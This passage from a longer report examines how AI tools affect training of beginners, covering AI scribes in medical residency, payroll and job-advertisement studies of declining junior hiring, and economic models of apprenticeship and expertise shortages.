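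Studies of residents have mostly measured workload. Wright, Kanaparthy and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes on Trainee Documentation Burden*, gave 47 trainees at Yale an AI scribe for two months. The trainees' average score on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 56.3 to 43.3, but they spent no less time on each note. They may have found editing less tiring than writing.

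Rotenstein and colleagues found a saving of 94 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments for their 37 residents, compared with 16 minutes for clinicians overall. But the residents who adopted the tool had been spending 6.2 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, while other residents spent about five. Afterwards, both groups spent about 4.9. The tool may have helped the slowest writers catch up, or some of them might have got faster without it. Residents also saw only about nine clinic patients a week, so eight scheduled hours could be most of a week's clinic rather than a day's.

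None of this shows whether residents learn less. *From authoring to editing* found no study that had measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate, whether trainees catch errors in AI drafts, or how the drafts affect their reasoning.

### Templates, copied notes and human scribes

Doctors were already writing less of their notes themselves long before AI scribes arrived. Electronic records let them fill in templates, import test results and paste in the previous day's note. Wang and colleagues examined more than 23,000 hospital progress notes at the University of California, San Francisco, and reported in 2017 that clinicians had typed only 18% of the text. They had copied 46%, and the rest was imported by the software. Residents had typed about 12% of the text in their notes.

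If residents were already typing so little, AI scribes may take away less practice than critics fear. But a progress note updates an existing account, and the few new sentences may contain the day's reasoning. An AI scribe also drafts the note for a first visit, when the trainee has nothing to copy and must make sense of the patient's account. Copying doesn't seem to have caused an obvious collapse in doctors' reasoning, though a gradual decline would be hard to detect.

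Human scribes are a closer precedent because they also listen to the visit and write the note for the doctor to sign. MGRI Blog's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026) describes a study of more than 198,000 emergency department visits in which human scribes saved senior doctors about 3.3 minutes per note, compared with 1.6 for AI scribes. But human scribes mostly worked for doctors who already knew how to write notes, so their use provides little evidence about never-skilling.

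Many human scribes in the United States hope to get into medical school, and the job lets them hear how doctors question patients and explain decisions. Wisconsin's health system cut the number of practitioners using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 after it adopted AI, saving $4.4 million. Some remote scribes don't plan to become doctors, so it isn't clear how many aspiring doctors lost jobs as a result.

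### Rules for trainees

Educators most often propose delaying trainees' access to AI scribes. AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) summarises seven guardrails from a pilot in an internal medicine residency, where 48 residents produced nearly 1,000 AI-assisted notes in six months. The guardrails include having residents master documentation before using AI and edit every draft. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* similarly proposes giving trainees access only after supervisors have seen them write adequate notes alone.

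Shafazand and colleagues suggest different rules for different stages of training. Medical students would write unaided by default and use AI notes only for comparison. Both students and residents would write their own assessment and plan before opening any AI draft, and would see some patients without AI. One of the three authors works for Suki, which sells an AI scribe, so commercial interest doesn't explain their caution.

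The rule about the assessment and plan seems the most promising, because trainees still do the part of the note they learn from while software does the clerical part. They would form their own judgment first, as when they read an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings, which would take a few minutes per patient. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* suggests a similar approach for all doctors, in which the tool prompts them to confirm or refine key conclusions instead of filling them in.

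*From authoring to editing* proposes also teaching trainees to edit, using simulated visits and drafts with planted errors. Some drafts would be factually correct but emphasise the wrong things, which is closer to what a supervisor has to notice. The exercises could finally measure how many errors trainees catch.

These are mostly proposals, and few schools seem to have acted on them. In May 2026, *From authoring to editing* checked public material from the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes. Delay caused problems when hospitals introduced electronic records. Many medical schools restricted students' access, and the American Medical Association later observed that some first-year residents were poorly prepared to use the records.

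### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of AI scribes argue that trainees will gain something more valuable than the typing they give up. Oettl and colleagues think doctors will spend the time they save on patients, reasoning and practical skills. KevinMD's *How AI scribes can rescue clinical education from burnout* (2026) argues that supervisors with less paperwork could explain their thinking more often. Students learn when a doctor explains why one diagnosis is more likely than another, but overloaded doctors often stop doing so.

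This is plausible, and doctors do report paying more attention to patients. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians said so after using a scribe for 30 days, but there was no comparison group. AI scribes could also help supervisors, because a transcript shows which questions the trainee asked and which they forgot. A supervisor reading an ordinary note has to trust the trainee's account.

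Rotenstein and colleagues did not track what clinicians did with the time they saved. Total time in the electronic record fell slightly less than documentation time, so some of the saving may have gone into other record work, such as answering messages. Clinicians also saw about half a patient more per week, and the residents saw 2.6 more. For a resident who had been seeing nine, that is substantial extra practice, and it might teach them more than writing up the original nine by hand. It could also just mean a fuller schedule, with less time to think about each patient.

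The best evidence on teaching comes from research on human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Hess and colleagues of a scribe programme at two academic emergency departments. Doctors there spent 36% less time on documentation and estimated that they spent 30% more time with patients, but they reported no significant change in the time they spent teaching.

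## Hiring and payroll records for young workers

The last two sections were about how much residents would learn in their jobs. In other occupations, some beginners may not get a job at all. Employers in several countries have been hiring fewer beginners since 2022, but economists who have studied the records disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

### A gap of 19%

ADP processes payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for.

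Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025.

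The 11% is probably the better figure for this report's question. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a health aide lowers one of the two numbers and raises the other, so the gap partly counts the same person twice. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. Some of the missing jobs also had little to do with training experts, because the exposed occupations include bank tellers, receptionists and customer service staff as well as software developers.

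Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, so a general slump in those occupations can't explain the gap among young workers. That gap opened because firms hired fewer new people, not because they pushed young staff out. Fewer young workers left their jobs than before, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere.

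### Why the young might be more affected

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which new graduates learn from courses and textbooks, than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. To test this, they had an AI model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much the work relied on each kind of knowledge. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that relied heavily on codified knowledge, and faster for older workers in those that relied heavily on tacit knowledge.

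This is a rough test. Once the researchers account for how many workers in an occupation have degrees, the result for tacit knowledge remains significant but the result for codified knowledge does not. They also told the model to class law, medicine and programming as codified because people study them formally, although junior lawyers and residents learn much of law and medicine from practice, as earlier sections described. Still, if employers increasingly value tacit knowledge, it is a bad time to cut the jobs in which people acquire it.

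The researchers also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where users tended to hand whole tasks to Claude, and occupations where users tended to work through tasks with Claude did not show the same decline. The researchers consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the decline.

### Doubts about the payroll figures

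Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they can't establish how much of the employment gap AI caused. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their plain summary, lists several reasons for caution.

Differences in education may explain part of the decline. Occupations more exposed to AI employ many more graduates, and graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as what they missed at school and university during the pandemic. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves this to 9 points. In a larger set of firms, whose records start later, the adjusted figure is 6 points and could easily be due to chance. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's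 effect. If AI replaces knowledge that people acquire at university, employing many graduates is part of what makes an occupation vulnerable to it. The researchers therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment declined overall, but AI exposure made much less difference than in the full sample. This weakens the 19% figure as evidence about the professions. Most of the occupations in this report's earlier sections are graduate occupations.

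Another reason for caution is that the two sets of occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. This relative employment was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if firms had only been correcting for over-hiring, the fall should have stopped at the old level. This is a good argument that over-hiring isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out other lasting changes, such as remote work.

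Rising interest rates are another possible explanation. According to a Brookings review, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The review found the overall evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes the payroll gap. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not apply well to office jobs.

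The results also depend on method. When the researchers first published in August 2025, they compared occupations within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects a whole firm equally. That comparison showed that young workers' employment had fallen by about 11% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers have since extended the data, matched job titles to occupations more carefully and filled in missing occupations. The same comparison now shows a fall of about 5%, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held at roughly 12%.

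The American Community Survey, a large government survey, also shows a much smaller gap in young people's employment growth between the jobs most and least exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2 points in the survey and 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents explain part of the disagreement. The payroll figures are therefore more believable for banks and software companies than for the economy as a whole.

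### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

Exposure measures describe occupations, so they can't identify which employers use AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to identify these employers from job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had posted at least one advertisement for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build the technology into the firm's work or run it there. They searched for keywords, then had a language model judge whether each job fitted this definition. By March 2025, 10,433 American firms qualified, which made up 3.7% of the firms in the data but had about 16% of the jobs.

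According to LinkedIn résumés, junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had no similar change in trend. The main cause was again slower hiring, and fewer juniors left than before.

The definition misses what Hosseini and Lichtinger call "silent" adoption, in which employees use ChatGPT without their firm recruiting anyone to introduce it. Such firms fall into the comparison group, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. The estimate could also be too large, because firms that recruit AI specialists are larger than average and may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors. The researchers found no sign that interest rates hurt juniors at these firms more than juniors elsewhere.

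The decline began surprisingly early, within months of ChatGPT's release, when it could do far less than today's systems. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. If firms expected too much, they may start hiring juniors again, but this now looks less likely for tasks such as routine coding because AI has improved so quickly since 2023.

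The advertisements also provide rare, if rough, evidence of the work new recruits do. After 2023, firms that adopted AI became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in junior advertisements, with no similar change in senior ones. Tasks that had typically belonged to seniors did not measurably move into junior advertisements. Australian law firms say their graduates now move on to complex work sooner, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of such a shift among American employers.

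### Remote work as the rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that economists have been too quick to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring. It analyses 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to juniors fell to roughly 8–11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

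The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations on both measures and found a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Researchers who consider only AI exposure will therefore tend to attribute any effects of remote work to AI.

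Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring. In Lambert and Schindler's model, each junior takes up some of a senior's time and may eventually become a senior. Remote supervision takes more of the senior's time, so the junior is worth less to the firm now. If juniors also learn more slowly at home, they will be worth less later too. Research by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais supports this, finding that female software engineers received more feedback when they sat near their colleagues and that the youngest gained most. Lave's butchers' apprentices had a similar problem learning because they worked out of sight of the butchers.

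When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI exposure and remote work separately, the two seemed to explain the decline about equally well. When they included both, the estimate for remote work barely changed, while the one for AI shrank by about two thirds. Firms that had offered remote jobs in 2021–2022 later shifted away from juniors more than otherwise similar firms did. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable data on which firms had adopted AI. They don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, and say their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

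Brynjolfsson and colleagues dispute this. When they adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, their 18-point gap shrank only to about 15 points. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data and got the opposite result. The table gives the change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

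| Data | AI exposure alone | AI exposure with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work with AI exposure included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, 2023–2025 (Lambert and Schindler) | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Payroll, 2025 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | −1.06 | −1.52 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

The two teams may disagree partly because they define juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler use job title and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. Suppose a firm whose staff work from home starts to require two years' experience and hires a 25-year-old instead of a 22-year-old. The résumé data may record one junior fewer, while the payroll data still show a hire aged 22–25. The samples also differ, since online résumés tend to overrepresent office workers and the payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations.

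Such differences matter more because the measures of AI exposure and remote work overlap. To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, researchers have to rely on occupations that rank high on one measure and low on the other. Receptionists, for example, do work that is exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Lawyers are another example, because the usual measure gives them relatively low AI exposure for a job that people can do remotely. That classification looks doubtful given how AI has changed document review and legal research.

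The remote-work and AI explanations may also be connected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that took up remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. Work that people can do from home mostly involves receiving and producing text and files, which suits AI too. Hosseini and Lichtinger's study doesn't rely on exposure measures alone, but it can't fully separate the two explanations. Comparing juniors with seniors within each firm removes changes that affect both groups equally, but remote work may hurt juniors more.

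If remote work is mainly to blame, firms could bring juniors into the office more often or learn to supervise them better from a distance. Lambert and Schindler consider that a reason for optimism.

### Denmark, France and Canada

Danish researchers have the best data on who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly employment records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, adoption had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for early-career jobs.

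This is strong evidence against large early effects on people who had jobs. It is weaker evidence about people looking for work, because the surveys covered workers and the American decline came from reduced hiring. The records also end before coding agents and other more capable tools became common.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts have ended too, which is similar to the American pattern. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not differed significantly from employment at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*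 (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and notes that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate. The French figures therefore do not settle the dispute over remote work.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Lambert and Schindler's data show juniors' share of new hires falling in Canada as well, so the decline seems to have occurred there without a clear link to AI.

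The Nordic results are also mixed. In Norway, *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers with data back to 2015 saw a slight tendency for AI to affect people at the start of their careers, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. In Sweden, Lodefalk (2026) concludes from job advertisements that generative AI is shifting hiring away from entry-level workers more than it is changing the total number of people employers want.

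AI probably caused some of the loss of entry-level jobs, especially in American finance and technology, where several kinds of data agree. But the studies don't establish whether its contribution was minor or large.

### Why a shortage of experts would appear late

Even a large cut in junior hiring would take years to produce a shortage of experts. In an invented example, a firm has 100 senior staff, and 5% of them leave each year. It hires ten juniors a year, and half of them become senior after eight years. These five new seniors replace the five who leave each year, so the number stays at 100.

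Now suppose the firm cuts junior hiring by 20%, from ten a year to eight. Nothing happens to the number of seniors for the first eight years, because the people becoming senior joined before the cut. After that, only four a year become senior:

seniors next year = 0.95 × seniors this year + 4

The number falls to 99 in the first year of the decline and to about 92 by the tenth, 18 years after the cut. It eventually settles at 80, where 5% leaving each year means four departures, all of whom the firm replaces.

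The firm would also be slow to recover. If it noticed the shortage in year 18 and went back to hiring ten juniors, the number of seniors would keep falling for another eight years, to about 88, before the larger intakes were ready for senior work. The firm would start saving on juniors' salaries in the first year, though, which is one reason firms might stop training them.

A real firm might avoid the shortage. It could recruit seniors from competitors, although a whole profession can't do that. It might need fewer seniors if AI makes each one more productive. The eight remaining juniors might also get more attention, and if five of them became senior rather than four, there would be no shortage. But the example does show that a profession can have enough experts today and still run short later. If employers began cutting junior posts in 2023 and training takes eight years, the first effects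 would appear in about 2031, near the start of the period in which Lovett expects a shortage.

### Whether the people hired are learning

The same firm would have the same shortage if it kept hiring ten juniors a year but only four, instead of five, learned enough to do senior work. Its payroll records would show no drop in junior hiring. Its promotion records might not show the problem either, because a firm that judges juniors by their finished work could easily still promote five. As Lovett notes, employment data therefore can't reveal a loss of practice.

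Records of how people use AI have a similar limitation, which Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls the *stock–formation gap*. "Stock" is the expertise people already have, and "formation" is acquiring more. Anthropic's data on more than four million conversations with Claude, many of them with skilled professionals, show what people ask for and what they get back, but not whether they could do the task alone afterwards. Experiments such as Shen and Tamkin's do measure unaided skill, but those Fan reviews have at most about a thousand participants, and often far fewer.

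More encouragingly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment has held up better where AI complements workers. But we can't tell from this result whether those young people are learning, because working through a problem with Claude counts as complementary use even if a junior just agrees with its answers.

Fan claims only that current data can't settle whether AI is eroding skills across the population. To settle it, researchers would have to link people's AI use, with their consent, to their results on tests taken without AI. They would need to test each person at the start and again after a delay, including on problems the person had not seen before. They should also randomly assign whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or only an assessment of the user's own attempt.

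Codeforces comes fairly close to providing such data, because its contests regularly test what users can do, but it doesn't record who uses AI. Most employers could look up how often a junior uses the firm's AI tools, but they rarely test what that junior can do without them.

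## Who pays to train beginners when AI does their work

A firm that stops training juniors saves money, but other firms may bear much of the eventual shortage of experts. Long before AI, economists were studying why firms train people despite this incentive, and several have now added AI to their models.

### Becker's problem

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker explained why firms are reluctant to pay for *general* training, meaning training useful to any employer. Once the worker has the skill, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer a higher wage. Workers can still get the training by paying for it themselves, for instance by accepting low pay while they learn. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) summarises this argument, which is the basis of the training bargain.

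Suppose a firm pays a new analyst $80,000 a year for work worth $120,000. Senior staff spend time worth $30,000 teaching the analyst and correcting mistakes, so the firm is $10,000 ahead. After three years the analyst could earn far more elsewhere, but if they leave, the firm has already covered its costs.

Now suppose AI can do half of the analyst's work for almost nothing. The remaining work is worth $60,000, the teaching still costs $30,000, and the firm loses $50,000 a year, or $150,000 over three years. The firm could try to recover the money by underpaying the analyst later, but then a rival would hire them. It could also cut the starting salary to $30,000, but few graduates could live on that in an expensive city.

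Luis Garicano calls this the "AI-Becker problem" in his newsletter, Silicon Continent. In Becker's version, firms hold back from training because they might lose the trained worker, whereas Garicano's firms hold back because juniors no longer create any value while they learn. Garicano's claim is too strong, since the analyst in the example still produces $60,000 of work. AI could also make the analyst more productive. If it raised the value of their work to $110,000, the firm would break even.

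Firms can sometimes recover the cost of general training, too. According to research cited by Garicano and Rayo, this is because few employers may be competing for the worker, rivals may not know how good the training was, and finding a new job takes effort. The example therefore exaggerates how easily a trained analyst could leave.

Beginners could also buy practice instead of working in exchange for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a shift from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice" in simulations, and predicts that AI will make simulations far more efficient than learning on the job. In its model, the need for practice varies by field, from theoretical physics, where expertise is mostly theory, to entrepreneurship, where people have to learn by doing. But new graduates may have no money for simulations, and banks may be reluctant to lend it to them because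 a skill can't be repossessed if the borrower fails to repay.

### Why a firm trains people slowly

In Garicano and Rayo's model, an expert trains a novice who has no money. The expert can teach as fast as they like, and the knowledge is useful anywhere. Neither side can make a binding promise about the future, so the novice can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. If the expert taught everything on the first day, the novice would leave without doing any work in return. The expert therefore teaches gradually, so that the novice stays to learn more, and keeps everything the novice produces during training.

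The mathematical constant *e*, about 2.72, comes from calculating how long the expert should make the training last. A novice who leaves now can produce at their current level for the rest of their career, while one who stays gets nothing until training ends but then produces at the full level. Staying is only just worthwhile when current output equals full output discounted for the remaining years of training. A novice with many years left will therefore stay only if they know, and can produce, fairly little.

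Let *V* be what a fully trained person produces in a year, *r* the yearly discount rate and *T* the years of training. The novice's output grows at rate *r*, which exactly cancels the discounting, so each year of it is worth the same to the expert at the start of training. The total is

value to the expert = *T* × *V* × *e*^(−*rT*)

A longer training period gives the expert more years of output but less output each year. The total is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, and the novice then starts by producing *V*/*e*, or about 37% of full output. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) calls this the "1/*e* rule". The expert provides the training needed to reach that level for free, and the novice earns the rest by working.

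For example, if a trained lawyer produces $300,000 a year and the discount rate is 10%, training lasts ten years. The novice starts out producing about $110,000 a year, and the firm's share is worth $1.10 million when training begins. That share would be worth less if training lasted five years ($0.91 million) or fifteen ($1.00 million).

At a 5% discount rate, the model gives 20 years of training, longer than nearly any profession requires, so its figures aren't realistic forecasts. But they illustrate that some apprenticeships may last longer than the trade takes to learn because the extra time is profitable for the firm.

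### The expertise leverage ratio

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to this model. AI can do the simplest work alone, so novices have no useful work to exchange for training until they are better than AI. AI may also make trained experts more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says that AI does menial work almost for free, so "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". He describes the outcome as a race between a rising floor, what AI can do alone, and a rising ceiling, what a trained person can do with AI.

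The *expertise leverage ratio* compares the two, but Garicano and Rayo define it differently in different versions of their paper. *A Theory of Career Viability* divides the output of a fully trained graduate by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. *A Theory of Apprenticeship Viability* divides the graduate's value with AI by what AI produces alone. The "career" version is probably the later one, since Kellogg Insight cited it in April 2026. The two definitions should give similar ratios, because a novice who barely outperforms AI produces about as much as AI does. The ratios could differ if that novice also gets a lot of help from AI.

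If the ratio is above *e*, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. In the earlier model, the firm wants the novice to start at 1/*e* of full output, so AI that produces less than that replaces only work the novice would never have done. If AI produces more, the novice has to start at a higher level and has less knowledge left to earn through work, so training gets shorter.

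The table applies the earlier formula to the same law firm, still with a 10% discount rate. It assumes the firm keeps everything a trainee produces once the trainee is better than AI.

| Situation | AI alone, per year | Trained lawyer, per year | Ratio | Trainee's starting output | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $300,000 | – | $110,000 | 10 | $1.10 million |
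| AI far behind | $100,000 | $400,000 | 4 | $147,000 | 10 | $1.47 million |
| AI halfway | $200,000 | $400,000 | 2 | $200,000 | 6.9 | $1.39 million |
| AI close behind | $300,000 | $400,000 | 1.33 | $300,000 | 2.9 | $0.86 million |

With a ratio of 4, the firm gains from AI and trains people for as long as before. With a ratio of 2, the guarantee no longer applies, but training is still more profitable than before AI because trained lawyers have become more productive. A ratio below *e* is therefore only a warning sign that training could collapse. With a ratio of 1.33, the firm earns less than it did before AI. If each trainee takes up $900,000 of partners' time, the firm will stop hiring them.

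A firm would struggle to use this test because it would have to estimate what AI could do alone, and what a graduate could do with AI, for each year of training. A ratio of 4 today could fall to 2 before the first trainee has finished.

In the model, routine work is also only a way to pay for training. Novices learn from what the expert tells them, and could learn everything in a day if the expert allowed it. Shortening the training therefore doesn't reduce what they learn in the model, and even removes some waste. But if beginners need routine work to build tacit knowledge, as much of the research on apprenticeship suggests, a trainee who finishes in 2.9 years may not be an expert.

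### When fewer beginners learn from the best

AI could slow the spread of expertise even if every beginner still found a job, according to the June 2026 version of another economic model. In the model, people work for one period as novices and one as experts, and novices become exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Each expert needs several novices for routine tasks that machines can't do. There aren't enough novices for every expert, so only the best experts have any. The best experts' methods therefore spread, and each generation is more skilled than the last.

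In the model's numerical example, each working expert needs 1.7 novices, so the best 59 of every 100 experts train all 100 novices. When machines take over more of the routine tasks, each expert needs only 1.2. All 100 novices still have jobs, but they now train under 83 experts, and about 29 of them learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to have any novices.

In the example, output immediately rises by 68% because machines do the tasks better and more experts can work. But growth falls from 30% per period to about 10%. After three periods, the economy is no larger than it would have been without the new machines, and after four it is 16% smaller. That takes 30 to 40 years if each period lasts ten years, as the example's discounting suggests. Total output, with later years discounted, is about 18% lower, even before subtracting the cost of the machines.

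These parameters are invented, and the June 2026 version omits earlier estimates of how much AI might slow American growth. The model therefore supports the claim that growth could fall, but doesn't show by how much.

In this model, top experts automate too much because novices can't pay them enough for training. Working under the best expert is worth a great deal to a novice's career, but the most the novice can offer in return is to work for free. The expert can't collect the rest of that value, and so ignores it when deciding whether to use a machine.

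The result reverses if AI saves top experts so much supervision that they can run more projects and take on more novices in total, or if it creates enough valuable new tasks for novices. AI also does no harm when it takes over tasks that involve no contact with the expert, such as the meat-wrapping that kept apprentices away from the butchers in Lave's example.

Research on earlier downturns suggests that a first job can affect a career for a long time. Oyer found in 2006 that economists who graduated into a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers later. But there is no systematic evidence yet that AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors. As the section on law noted, a graduate might now get more practice at a midsize firm than at a famous one. In the model, that would be a loss if the famous firm has the better lawyers, because novices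 learn everything their mentor knows however little they practise.

### When only the hard tasks teach

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) assumes nearly the opposite, that people become experts only by practising without AI on work that has real consequences. The paper, revised in October 2026, extends a model by Caosun and Aral in which a manager trades a worker's long-term skill for more output now. It applies the model to a whole firm with juniors and seniors, where AI covers a growing share of the tasks.

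Juniors can become seniors only by working on the tasks that AI doesn't cover. If AI's share of the work rises from 60% to 90%, the share left to learn from falls from 40% to 10%. Juniors used to start with routine tasks and work up to difficult ones. In this model they have to start with the difficult ones, and a firm stops producing its own seniors unless it gives juniors such work and makes them answerable for it.

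The simulated firm still employs juniors, however. In every version of the simulation where the number of juniors reaches a low point, that point is 2027. AI then gets good enough for juniors to do some of the seniors' work at about a third of the cost. Juniors' share of the staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035, or to 75% if the firm captures its seniors' judgment in its own AI system. Juniors' loss of practice would be severe even though the loss of posts would be temporary.

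The harm also comes late. The firm loses no output until 2032, when it first has fewer seniors than it needs. The loss is 1.5% of its tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to do the work AI doesn't cover falls much sooner and further, by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050. A manager judged on the next three years, as in the model, has little reason to prevent this.

Catrinescu estimates that workers financed 93% of the cost of building the skills that AI replaces in a typical team, while the firm pays only for software licences. This fits Becker's view that workers pay for general training. Catrinescu uses the estimate to describe who paid, and doesn't claim that it makes AI inefficient.

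The model's dates are very uncertain because Catrinescu set the speed of AI adoption in advance and nobody has measured how fast AI absorbs experts' tacit knowledge. The result about training also follows almost directly from the assumption that people gain no tacit knowledge when they practice with AI. The main medical evidence for that assumption is the Polish colonoscopy study of experienced doctors, but the trainees in Kraków and the law students in Minnesota seem to have learned while using AI. If people can learn from some of the work they do with AI, the supply of useful practice will shrink more slowly than in the model.

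### Expertise as a shared resource

Lovett compares professional expertise to a commons, a resource that many people use and nobody owns. In the usual example, a shared pasture, each farmer gains by adding another cow, but all the farmers share the damage to the grass, and eventually there is too little for any of them. Firms similarly hire from the same pool of experts, and each would rather other firms paid to train new ones.

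Suppose training an analyst costs a firm $150,000, as in the earlier example, and a trained analyst earns whichever firm employs them $200,000 more than they cost to employ. If half of trained analysts leave, the firm can expect to get back only $100,000 for each one it trains, a loss of $50,000, while the industry gains $50,000. Each firm can therefore sensibly decide not to train, but when they all do, they all end up worse off. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly contrasts the money a firm saves by cutting junior hiring with the resulting "generational thinning of expertise" across the industry.

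Something similar may already have happened to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions publicly. Catrinescu reports that programmers posted more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014, and about 1,400 in July 2026. Programmers who asked a chatbot instead got quick answers, but they no longer added to the public questions and answers that had helped to train both other programmers and the AI models. AI didn't cause all of the decline, which began before ChatGPT as search engines and documentation improved.

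The comparison with a pasture has limits because firms have to pay experts, while nobody pays to use the grass. If firms compete hard for trained analysts, wages will rise until most of that $200,000 goes to the analysts. Beginners then have a strong reason to pay for their own training, as Becker thought, but the main obstacle is that they have no money.

The solution depends on which account is right. If firms get most of the benefit of experts whom other firms trained, they need a way to share the cost of training. If the experts get most of it, beginners need a way to pay for training before it raises their earnings. Some of the benefit goes to neither firms nor experts, such as having people who can teach the next generation. A later section covers subsidies, residencies and similar proposals.

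Rising wages would also come too late to prevent a shortage, because experts' pay would go up only once they were already scarce.

### Whether anyone will need human checkers

All these arguments depend on the assumption that experts will still be worth having. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's gains from AI come largely from people who built their judgment before AI existed, and that their replacements won't be ready on schedule. The first claim is plausible, but it describes how people use today's AI. Someone who starts work in 2026 may not be senior until 2034, so the value of training them depends on how much human expertise working with AI will require by then.

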